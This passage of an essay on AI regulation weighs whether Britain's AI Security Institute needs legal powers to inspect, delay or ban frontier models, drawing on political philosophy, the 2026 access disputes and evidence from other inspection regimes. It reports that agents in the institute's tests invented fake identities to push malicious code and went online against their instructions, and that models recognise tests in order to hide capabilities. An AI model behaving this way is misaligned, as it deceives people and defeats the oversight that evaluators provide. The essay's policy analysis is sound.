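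Outsiders can also have a grievance. Waldron allows that people left out of a just arrangement may sometimes rightly demand to be included, as Bangladeshis might if rich countries shared wealth only among themselves. AI makes such demands easier to press, because what happens in a laboratory can harm people who live far from it. Anyone in the world might have used the open-source project that an agent targeted during the British institute's July tests. If a model that never leaves a Californian company's servers could attack hospitals in Leeds, British patients have a claim to have their safety considered when the company decides how to run it. That is a good reason for the United States to give them a say, or for both countries to set up a joint inspectorate, but it does not yet entitle British officials to inspect the servers themselves.

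## When a risk is serious enough to justify compulsion

A developer about to launch a model that testers consider dangerous has not hurt anyone yet and may never do so. The testers may be wrong, or nobody may misuse the model. A government that makes the developer open its model to testers, wait or cancel the launch may therefore be using force against a company that would have done no harm.

John Stuart Mill set the best-known limit on compulsion in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society may exercise power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others, and that their own good is not a sufficient reason. This harm principle clearly lets a government punish a company that has helped someone commit murder, but it is harder to apply to risk. If only actual harm counts, the police cannot stop a drunk driver until he hits someone, but if any risk counts, the state can prohibit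 almost any activity.

Mill accepted that liberty gives way to a "definite risk of damage", but he did not specify how large the risk must be. His discussion of poisons is more helpful. He thought the state could ban poison if people bought it only to commit murder, but a ban would also prevent its innocent uses. He proposed instead that sellers label poisons and record who bought them and why. A murderer could still get poison but would leave evidence.

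A chatbot's detailed answers about viruses can help both a medical researcher and a terrorist. Keeping records of customers is a mild remedy, but it mainly helps the police catch people afterwards, which is much less useful against someone who might start an epidemic.

### Stopping a risky act

Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher who believed that people have strong natural rights, discussed the problem of risk in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought few uses of government power were justified, so a restriction he would allow should be acceptable to most people.

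He begins by asking why society forbids anything, when it could let people do as they like and compensate their victims. Part of his answer is fear. Suppose someone tells a man, "I may break your arm next month, and if I do I will pay you $2,000." Even if $2,000 would fully make up for a broken arm, the man will spend the month afraid. If the law allowed this, everyone else would be afraid too, and nobody would compensate them for it. Also, some injuries are too severe for any payment to make up for, and people who cause harm may be unable to pay.

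All these reasons apply to a model that could help someone cause an epidemic. People would fear it, nobody can compensate the dead, and no developer could afford the damages. They apply much less to a model that might reveal customers' addresses, where the threat of damages may be enough.

Nozick then asks how small a chance of harm can be before imposing it stops violating someone's rights. One answer is to forbid any action for which the probability of harm multiplied by its size reaches a fixed figure. But believers in natural rights think that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, and if the figure were a penny, a one-in-a-million chance of doing $10,000 of damage would reach it. *Risk Ethics* points out that society would be impossible if people could not take small risks such as driving. Nozick acknowledged that he had found no principled place to draw the line.

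Nozick did find a distinction that doesn't depend on probability. Suppose a country has started the countdown on a device that has a small chance of conquering its neighbour. The neighbour is entitled to attack in self-defence. It isn't entitled to attack a country that is merely building up its army, even if experts put the chance of an eventual invasion just as high, because that harm depends on a decision to do wrong that nobody has made yet. Nozick suggests that others may forbid a dangerous process that needs no further decision, but not an innocent activity that only makes a later wrong more likely.

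A model that might break out of its test environment resembles the countdown, because the harm could occur without anyone at the company making another decision. A model that would be dangerous only if the company later released it without safeguards is more like the growing army. On Nozick's view, officials could stop a company from training the first kind of model, but with the second kind they would have to wait until the company decided on a reckless release.

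Misuse is harder to classify because a stranger makes the later wrong decision. Nozick's principle, as he first states it, would protect someone who publishes the plans of banks' alarm systems. He doesn't settle how far that protection should go, but he rejects the idea that holding the criminal fully responsible leaves no responsibility for anyone else. A developer with 100 million customers can predict that some will be malicious, even if it cannot tell which. It seems reasonable to count their likely misuse as part of the risk of the launch.

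### What a firm is owed for waiting

Nozick argues that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety sometimes owe compensation to the person they stop. His example is an epileptic who is not allowed to drive. The man might have driven all his life without hurting anyone, and in a society built around cars he is at a serious disadvantage without one. The people who are safer as a result should pay him the difference between what he would have spent on a car and what he must now spend on taxis.

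People who stop a man from playing Russian roulette on them owe him nothing. They also owe nothing to a manufacturer whom they stop from using an efficient but very dangerous process. The manufacturer loses his most profitable option, but he is no worse off than other people, who also have to earn a living safely. He might have a claim to compensation if the process were his only way to earn a living.

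A large developer that has to delay one model by three weeks loses money but still has other products to sell. A start-up with a single model and two months' cash has a stronger case against the delay, because it could go out of business.

Another passage in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* implies more compensation for firms made to wait. Nozick imagines private agencies that protect their clients from unfair punishment. An agency might delay a punishment because it doesn't know whether the punisher's method is reliable. If the method turns out to be reliable, the agency owes the punisher full compensation for the delay. If not, the agency owes only enough to remove any disadvantage. By analogy, a developer could recover all its losses if its model proved safe, but much less if the model proved dangerous.

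If regulators had to compensate developers for mistaken delays, they would have a reason to test quickly and avoid careless orders. Nozick thought that having to pay compensation would generally stop the public from imposing restrictions that cost more than they were worth. But a regulator with a small budget might stop issuing justified orders too. If each delay cost a developer $50 million, ten false alarms would cost the regulator $500 million. Much of the benefit would also go to foreigners who paid nothing towards it. A cheaper scheme could cover the running costs of small firms during a mistaken delay and leave large ones to bear their own losses.

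Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* that Nozick's wider attempt to derive a state from natural rights fails at every step, and that believers in natural rights should therefore doubt that any state is justified. If Warren is right, they should also doubt that any regulator is justified. People who accept the state for other reasons can still use Nozick's account of who should pay for safety.

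### Sharing risks fairly

Later philosophers have tried to explain how people can have a right against risk without that right bringing ordinary life to a halt. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two of the proposed solutions: ignoring risks below some threshold, and requiring compensation whenever someone infringes the right. It concludes that both face serious practical problems.

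The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a different approach in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He thinks that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that exposure is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage. For example, a woman can accept the danger from her neighbours' cars because she drives too, and because ambulances and delivery vans use the same roads.

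It matters who benefits from the risk. A frontier model may endanger people who never use it and live in countries where the developer sells nothing, and these people impose no comparable risk on the developer. The developer may say that AI will discover medicines for everyone, which would count in its favour if it were true and poor patients could afford the medicines. On Hansson's view, an inspection could help make the risk fair, because inspectors would check it for people who cannot check it themselves.

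*Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* adds that it is wrong to impose a risk of damage greater than anyone could realistically repair. A hospital can usually restore its computers after a cyber-attack, but a country might not be able to restore every hospital's computers at once. Endörfer thinks that for smaller harms from very useful activities, a duty to compensate the victims is often a better compromise than a ban. A regulator could follow both suggestions by leaving ordinary harms to the courts and issuing orders only to prevent damage that no court could put right.

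### Inspection, delay and prohibition

A company loses much less by letting testers examine a model for two weeks than by cancelling its release, so it would be odd to demand the same evidence of risk before compelling either one.

An inspection takes up engineers' time and creates some risk that secrets will leak. To require one, officials should need only good reason to think that models of the kind being inspected could do great harm. They should not need evidence against the particular developer, because the developer usually holds that evidence and a test is the main way to get it. Police work on the same basis when they breath-test every driver at a checkpoint without accusing any of them.

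A. John Simmons's theory might allow such inspections, even though it doesn't let a bystander search her neighbours' cellars in case one of them has a bomb. An ordinary cellar is almost certainly harmless. But if a street had three fireworks factories, the residents could reasonably ask for someone to check all three, even if the owners had perfect safety records.

Nozick would be more reluctant. He counts even a duty to report to an official once a week as a "preventive restraint", and he leaves little room for those. But he also argues, in discussing private punishment, that if people know an act will violate someone's rights unless a certain condition is met, they may not act until they have confirmed that it is met, from the best position they can reach. A developer knows that its launch will wrong people unless the model is reasonably safe, so it should make sure of that first, and its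 own tests may not be enough if the institute has better ones.

The same rule applies to the regulator. Banning a safe model wrongs the developer, so the regulator should not base a ban on a poor test when a better one is available.

Inspecting developers who are not suspected of wrongdoing is easier to defend if the inspections cover every developer of comparable models, or choose among them at random, so that officials cannot single out a company they dislike. Testers should also demand only the access they need, and not ask for the weights when a chat window would do. Nozick suggests that the public should perhaps pay compensation even for minor restrictions, and a government could easily afford to pay for the time engineers spend on inspections. Constitutional law also limits searches, and these limits vary by country.

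A developer whose release is delayed loses income and perhaps its lead over rivals, so officials should need a finding about the particular model before they order a delay. The finding should show that the danger is serious and that a further test or a fix could settle the matter in the time allowed, but it need not show that the model is probably dangerous. If nothing officials might learn during the delay would change their decision, they are in effect banning the model and should have to justify a ban.

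Because a ban blocks the whole product, it normally requires a result that has held up under a second test and the developer's reply, and a good reason to think that no milder order would work. The size of the possible harm can change these requirements.

### When most alarms are false

In a hypothetical example, developers want to release 100 models, two of which are dangerous. A test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On average, it will flag 1.6 of the dangerous models and 9.8 of the 98 safe ones, so about six in seven flags will be false.

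Most of the test's flags are false because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones, not because the test is especially bad. If 20 of the 100 models were dangerous, the same test would flag 16 dangerous models and eight safe ones, so two in three flags would be right. Nobody knows the true proportion of dangerous models, so a regulator cannot use the test's accuracy alone to work out how much to trust a flag.

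Suppose the regulator holds the flagged models back and gives them a second test, which is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first. It flags about 1.3 of the 1.6 dangerous models but only one of the 9.8 safe ones, so more than half of the models that fail both tests are dangerous. But the second test also clears, on average, 0.3 dangerous models that the first caught.

Whether this is worth it depends on how much harm a dangerous model would cause. Suppose wrongly banning a safe model costs the developer and the public $1 billion in total, and holding a model back for a second test costs $50 million. The table shows the total cost for all 100 models, including the harm from dangerous models that the first test missed.

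| Harm from each dangerous model released | Release all flagged models | Ban all flagged models | Hold them for a second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $10 billion | $11.8 billion | $5.2 billion |
| $100 billion | $200 billion | $49.8 billion | $73.6 billion |

If a dangerous model does $5 billion of harm, a second test is much better than either ignoring the first test or imposing an automatic ban, and the ban is the worst option. The ban becomes better than a second test when the harm reaches about $26 billion. At $100 billion, the ban is the best option, although most of the banned models are safe.

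Even then, the regulator could keep a flagged model off the market until it passed several different tests, rather than ban it permanently. It should also worry about the models that passed the first test, because the dangerous ones among them, at $100 billion each, account for $40 billion of the $49.8 billion. Improving that test could therefore be worth far more than responding more harshly to models that fail it.

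Test results are usually more informative than a flag alone, because they can also show how often a jailbreak works. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) distinguishes two ways of thinking about risk, and its title suggests that the contrast is between how probable a harm is and how abnormal it would be. Misuse is normal when a jailbreak works every time, whereas a malicious user would need extraordinary luck to misuse a model that gives one bad answer in ten million. The regulator has a stronger case for acting on the jailbreak, even if it cannot estimate the probability of harm in either case.

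The assumption that the two tests make independent mistakes is also optimistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how models behave in use. It adds that models have become better at telling tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed.

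A model that behaves well because it recognises a test will probably recognise other tests of the same kind. If the test in the example therefore catches only 40% of dangerous models, it misses an average of 1.2 of the two dangerous models instead of 0.4, and repeating it helps very little. A second team should use different methods, perhaps examining the model's internal workings or watching how a small group of customers uses it. Poor tests are therefore a reason to distrust a pass as well as a fail, and they strengthen the case for wide powers of inspection more than for automatic bans.

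### Precaution and the cost of waiting

Supporters of stronger powers can reply that governments should not wait for good evidence when the harm would be irreversible. Governments applied this idea to the environment in the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under the declaration, they may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage.

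Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The same reasoning is a sensible answer to a developer that demands proof of an attack before it will delay a launch, because a company can release a delayed model next month, but nobody can recall published weights. Since the declaration asks for cost-effective measures, officials still have to compare the cost of an order with the harm it might prevent. The principle also doesn't make every imaginable danger a reason to act. If it did, a regulator could ban any model by describing a bad enough disaster, and the developer could never prove the disaster impossible.

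The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a further objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005), that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action because regulation creates risks of its own. Delaying a model that is good at biology may delay a treatment, and delaying the most careful developer may help a careless one catch up. People tend to overlook these harms because a patient who dies for lack of an undiscovered drug cannot know that regulation delayed it.

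A regulator should therefore explain why it expects releasing a model to be more dangerous than delaying it. The explanation can be strong even when the estimates are rough. If the worst result of release is an epidemic and the worst result of delay is a useful product arriving three weeks late, the delay is worthwhile. The two dangers are much closer for a model that finds flaws in software. Hospitals and banks could use it to repair their systems, and if criminals already have a similar model, every week of delay leaves those systems exposed. It might be better to give defenders the model immediately and make everyone else wait.

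## Whether voluntary access can be relied on

A regulator can compare the dangers of releasing and delaying a model only if somebody has tested it. Britain's institute has relied on developers' consent for three years, which is long enough to judge the arrangement. It has worked better than critics might expect, but it failed for several weeks in the autumn of 2026.

### What consent has delivered

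Voluntary access started badly. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, developers agreed to submit new models to the institute. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that by the following May the institute had still been unable to test some developers' models before release. Greg Clark, who chaired the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called on the next government to name any company that withheld a model from testing.

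Access then improved without a law. In late 2024 the British and American institutes published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The British institute had assessed 30 models by the end of 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the defence think tank RUSI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

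A success rate is hard to calculate from these totals because there seems to be no public list of models the institute requested but did not get. Some access also came late. Google told TIME in August 2025 that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing the model that March. Testers can still find flaws at that stage, but too late to affect the decision to launch.

In April 2026 the institute evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and found that it could exploit security weaknesses. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Those governments could not test the model themselves, and Anthropic was not an ideal source. The institute had less reason than a company to play down a model's dangers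 to reassure regulators or to exaggerate its power to impress customers.

The institute's August 2026 report on agents' unsanctioned actions in its July tests embarrassed the developers, which put more strain on their goodwill. The institute did not reveal whose agent had invented online identities to get malicious code approved, but Anthropic confirmed the agent was its own and thanked the institute, according to The Insider's *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей*. OpenAI said its agent had twice gone online in ways its instructions forbade, and promised to meet national institutes and other evaluators to discuss how to run risky tests safely.

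The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told The Indian Express that the versions the institute tested were not available to the public. If the developers had not consented to the testing, people would therefore have had to rely on what the companies chose to disclose about them.

The institute then looked for similar behaviour in a newer model. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that OpenAI's model created fake identities and pushed malicious code into open-source projects. A supply-chain attack corrupts software that other people build on. This time the projects were simulated too, so no real maintainer was at risk.

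Testing successive models lets the institute see whether a problem is getting worse. But it could not do this with Anthropic's next Mythos model, even though Mythos 5 had accounted for most of the bad behaviour in July.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, for approved partners only. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that the company had declined to submit the model to the British institute while giving access to similar American organisations. The institute had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. British officials told the Financial Times they were worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

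Anthropic's announcement made the lack of foreign access sound less like a snub. The company wrote that only a set of American organisations had the model, and that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to foreign partners as quickly as possible (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, made the same point in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as writing that Anthropic had "made clear" at the launch that nobody outside the United States had access. He added that the institute spoke daily with its industry partners, including Anthropic, and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

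Neither Anthropic nor the institute had an interest in calling this a refusal, since both presumably wanted the relationship to continue. It is unclear from their statements whether Anthropic decided alone or at the US government's request.

 Their statements leave it unclear whether Anthropic made the decision alone or the US government had asked for it.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy "with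 every new frontier model". Stan writes that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

Once a model is on general sale, the institute can use it like any other customer, but only with the safeguards on and too late to influence the launch. It did not have even this access to Mythos 5.1.

Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who cite a Telegraph report of 11 October. They seem to count from Politico's report, so the institute may have lacked access to some models for longer. By 11 October, Mythos 5.1 had been out for almost six weeks.

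On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he said the government had spent weeks working with Washington and the developers to retain access, including at the King's gathering for AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the UN General Assembly in New York. The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Narayan did not list all the models it was now testing. The White House had reportedly made its request to OpenAI and Anthropic, so access to a Google model did not prove that the dispute was over.

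Better evidence about OpenAI came on 1 December, when the institute published results for GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models, tested without their usual safeguards, solved Zero Energy, a simulated attack on a company's network that had taken five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The institute plans to try other companies' models on further tests.

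The voluntary system recovered fairly quickly, but only after ministers had spent weeks negotiating for access that Britain had previously received routinely.

### What a statute would have changed

Britain's institute can lose access because a developer refuses, because another government asks the developer to refuse, or because the model arrives too late to test properly. A British law would help much more with some of these problems than with others.

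Some companies seem simply to have refused access to their models in early 2024, although their reasons are not public. A law backed by fines would probably have secured access if the companies wanted British customers. Greg Clark's proposal to name them might also have been enough, since they had made their promise in public.

Requests from the White House are harder to refuse. In June 2026 the same cyber office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reports that OpenAI agreed.

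OpenAI was free to refuse, but Anthropic had withdrawn two models under export controls two weeks earlier. President Trump's June order had promised a voluntary process for sharing models with the government, but OpenAI executives said it did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reports, citing CNBC, that by August both companies needed government approval for the lists of partners who could use their most advanced models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

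A British legal duty would have given OpenAI and Anthropic a respectable reason to turn down the September request. They could have told the White House that British law left them no choice, which they could not say about a voluntary agreement. But if the administration had cared enough, it could have imposed export controls again. The companies would then have faced conflicting laws. They would probably have obeyed the American one and delayed their British launches, leaving Britain without the test or the product.

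A statute might not have covered Mythos 5.1. Anthropic offered that model only to American organisations, so a duty to submit models before selling them in Britain would not have applied. Whether Parliament could impose a broader duty is a question of jurisdiction.

An agreement with Washington would be more useful against this kind of interference, and diplomacy seems to have restored access in October. Britain might also have more influence if it acted with France, Germany and Canada, which Kendall named in April as partners on AI security, because a developer would lose far more by staying out of all four markets. Even a weak British law could require developers to tell the institute when they withhold a model and why, so that Parliament would not have to find out from newspapers.

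There seems to be no public case in which a developer offered a model promptly and the institute ran out of time. The institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro late, but Google could presumably have shared it sooner. Lack of time may become a bigger problem if American officials always get models first. Under the June order, they can have a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. If a developer planned to launch five days after those partners received the model, British testers would have only five days.

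Five days can be enough for a test that is ready to run, since the July tests of agents took four. But the testers would have little time to investigate a surprising result, and the developer would have even less to fix any flaw it revealed. A statute could require developers to submit a model at least three weeks before launching it in Britain. They could comply by sharing the model earlier or by delaying the British launch, and under pressure from Washington they might well choose to delay.

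### Whether companies keep their promises

Developers have promised governments more than access for testing. In 2023 leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which included testing models before release and protecting their weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) uses a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on these commitments, based on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The average for protecting weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

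A company with a zero may have had excellent security for its weights but published nothing about it, perhaps for security reasons. But outsiders cannot rely on a promise they cannot check, and employees who know the truth may be reluctant to speak. Former employees told the Commons business committee about commercial pressures and contractual restrictions that discourage staff from raising concerns, the Society for Computers & Law reports. A power to inspect would help even if every company were keeping its word, because officials could confirm it.

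At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published policies in 2025. That is most of the signatories, but publishing a policy is much easier than withholding a profitable model to comply with it.

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares voluntary commitments and the British institute with four other arrangements, including the EU's AI Act and American regulation of medical devices that use AI. He rates each arrangement on the same six questions, from "strong" to "failing". He made all 36 ratings himself and acknowledges that another analyst could reasonably reach different conclusions.

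Rost's test of accountability is useful even without his ratings. It requires that an overseer can see what a company does, make the company explain itself, and impose consequences if the explanation is poor. Rost rates the American medical regulator strong on this test, partly because it can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation. Under a voluntary agreement, Britain's institute can see a model and question the developer about it, but cannot impose consequences.

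Rost also gives a reason to doubt that legal powers would solve the problem. In his sample, the most capable models are subject to some of the weakest institutions, so he cannot tell whether oversight is poor because the institutions are weak or because the models are hard to oversee. If the main difficulty is the models, a government could pass a good statute and still learn less than it hoped.

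### How deep the access goes

A developer can keep its promise of access and still give testers too little to work with. For the RUSI study, Hurel and colleagues held three workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts, including AI company staff, about what evaluators need and what could go wrong. They distinguish three levels of access.

| Level | What evaluators get | What it is good for |
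|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers and refusals, with basic documentation | Basic outside checks and finding some vulnerabilities |
| Grey-box | Some internal data, such as the probabilities behind each word and the model's raw reasoning; the ability to train it further; fuller documentation | Drawing out hidden capabilities and finding more vulnerabilities |
| White-box | The weights, training data, internal signals and the developer's own test results | Probably the most accurate assessment of risk |

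With black-box access, testers can try only a limited number of prompts, and their assumptions influence which ones they try. They may also misunderstand why a model behaves as it does. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The model may lack the knowledge, its training may have taught it to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. Thieves who stole the weights could easily get round the filter and might be able to undo the training, but they could not extract knowledge the model never had. Testers who see only the refusal cannot tell how dangerous such a theft would be.

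Developers have partly addressed this problem by switching off safeguards, as they did for the British tests in July and for Zero Energy, but that does not by itself let testers see how the model reached its answers. After the July tests, Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a Californian non-profit, thought that Mythos 5 had apparently known it was deceiving a real person. The model's raw reasoning would be good evidence of whether it had, and a transcript of the agent's messages would be weaker evidence.

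Rost argues that even white-box access does not solve the problem of models that recognise a test and change their behaviour. Researchers still cannot read a model's intentions from its weights as an accountant can read a company's debts from its books.

Deeper access also makes it easier to steal or damage a model. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of security risk, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen passwords and access that continues after a test has ended. If ten governments each held a copy of the weights, thieves would have ten more targets. They recommend giving evaluators only the access each test requires, for a limited time. A team looking for jailbreaks may need only a chat window, while a team investigating deception may need the raw reasoning or the weights, and could examine them on the developer's own machines.

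Google funded the study and developers took part in the workshops, so its emphasis on theft is not surprising. The study also covers private evaluators but not government ones. An institute with security-cleared staff might protect a model better than a small private firm, though foreign spies might also be more interested in the institute.

Legal power could do more to deepen access than to increase the number of models tested. Developers have often let the institute test their models, but they refused to hand over weights in 2023. The law would have to be more precise than the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, whose signatories promise outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Hurel and colleagues note that nobody agrees on what sufficient access means. If Parliament copied the phrase, a developer could offer a chat window and argue for months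 that it had complied. It would be better to let the institute specify the access it needs for each test, with reasons, and to give the developer a few days to propose a safer way to answer the same question.

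## What compulsory inspection has achieved in other fields

Officials with a legal right to a model's weights would learn more about the model, but that would not necessarily make it safer. Nobody can yet measure whether compulsory testing makes AI safer, because the European Commission's powers are too new. Officials have inspected factories and ships for much longer, and economists have worked out what some of those inspections achieved.

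### Random inspections of American workplaces

Inspectors tend to go where accidents have just happened, which makes it hard to tell whether inspections prevent accidents. Inspections can look useless if those workplaces stay dangerous, or effective if the workplaces just had a run of bad luck and would have returned to normal anyway. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace regulator, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection, which let economists avoid this problem.

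Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of the workplaces that Cal/OSHA picked at random for inspection with 409 eligible workplaces that it did not pick, each matched to an inspected one by industry and region. Testifying to Congress about the study, Levine (2012) said that random inspections cut annual injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined. They counted injuries from insurance claims instead of firms' own accident logs, because inspectors often make firms keep better logs, which can then show more injuries even if the workplace has become safer.

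The inspections did not noticeably hurt business. Inspected firms were about as likely as the others to survive, and the researchers found no sign that their payrolls or sales grew more slowly. But the estimate for sales is very imprecise, ranging from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%, so some firms' owners may have suffered real losses that the study could not detect.

Levine described the study as a randomised trial, the "gold standard" for this kind of question, but the Department of Labor reviewed it and rated the evidence of cause and effect only "moderate". Cal/OSHA chose the inspected firms at random, but the researchers did not have its selection list, so they had to build the control group by matching. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip a selected firm. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes it likely that the inspections caused at least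 some of the later difference in injuries.

The same three researchers later studied a real lottery, which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had used to choose which of 13,251 unusually dangerous workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports a much smaller effect. Workplaces that OSHA chose had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work over the year of the inspection and the next three. Where an inspection took place, the reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, calls this highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence, since chance would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time.

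*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) is more favourable to the federal programme, estimating that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. It covers a longer period than the lower estimate, which makes no allowance for the quarter of workplaces not chosen for inspection that OSHA inspected later anyway. At about $3,400 an inspection, even the lower estimate looks like good value.

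But these studies measure what one more inspection adds to a system that already has fines and orders. None of them compares having legal power with not having it, because even the uninspected firms had to follow the same safety rules and their managers knew an inspector might come. Britain is considering whether to create such a system for AI. Creating one could have an effect larger than 9%, because firms may take more care when they merely expect a visit, or smaller, if nobody knows what inspectors should look for.

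### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its dirtiest plants to have a pollution audit every year. Private auditors measure the emissions and report to the state's pollution board, which can close a plant or cut off its electricity. The plants chose and paid their own auditors until economists changed the arrangement for some of them. Audits often sold for less than it cost to take the measurements.

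*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the board, on 473 plants. The researchers chose about half the plants at random, assigned their auditors by lot, and paid the auditors a flat fee from a central fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees (then about $900), nearly twice the usual price. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned more.

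Under the old system, auditors greatly underreported pollution. For suspended particles, a common air pollutant, they reported that 7% of readings were over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, low enough for the plant to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

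Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with almost all of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because the board rarely took severe action over small violations. When a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, under 10% of the board's actions were closure warnings or power cuts, compared with over 70% when it was more than ten times the limit. A plant that was slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, so its managers had little reason to spend money on filters.

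In Gujarat, accurate information changed behaviour mainly where a serious penalty was likely to follow. This matters for proposals that would let officials test a model but not restrict it. A developer that must submit to a test, but knows that nobody can act on the result, is in much the same position as a plant slightly over the pollution limit, which was unlikely to face a serious penalty.

The experiment also suggests that licensed AI auditors would need more than a code of ethics. But it tested all the changes together, so it cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had some effect of its own. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people repeating the readings might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. Around 30% of the plants filed no audit in a typical year,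 although the board could close them for it.

At the same time, the researchers tried the simpler remedy of inspecting more often. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* reports that they assigned 481 plants to receive extra visits from the board's own inspectors and kept 479 for comparison. Inspections more than doubled, but compliance rose only slightly (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018).

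The researchers blame poor targeting. They had required the board to assign the extra visits at random, and these found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the board chose itself. When the board made its own choices, it visited half the plants less than once a year and the ones it most suspected up to ten times. Using a simulation rather than direct experimental results, the researchers estimate that an inspection the board chose cut pollution three times as much as a random one. American evidence also suggests that targeting matters. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better.

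These results are in tension with the idea that a fair inspector should visit everyone equally or choose at random. An AI regulator could largely avoid this tension because there are few enough frontier developers for it to give every model a basic test. Testers could then spend the rest of their time on the models that worried them most, and publish their reasons for choosing them.

### Investigators who cannot give orders

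The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes and major accidents on railways, roads and water. It has strong powers to gather evidence but almost none to require changes. Its staff can enter the site, take wreckage away for tests, and subpoena witnesses and documents, but they cannot ground an aircraft or fine an airline. The board makes recommendations, and in aviation the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, usually decides whether to act on them.

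By the board's own count, recipients have adopted roughly four in five of its recommendations. That is impressive for a body that cannot enforce them, but the board itself judges whether a response is good enough, and its members may avoid recommending things that nobody will do. The count also gives a new line in a pilot's manual the same weight as a billion-dollar safety system.
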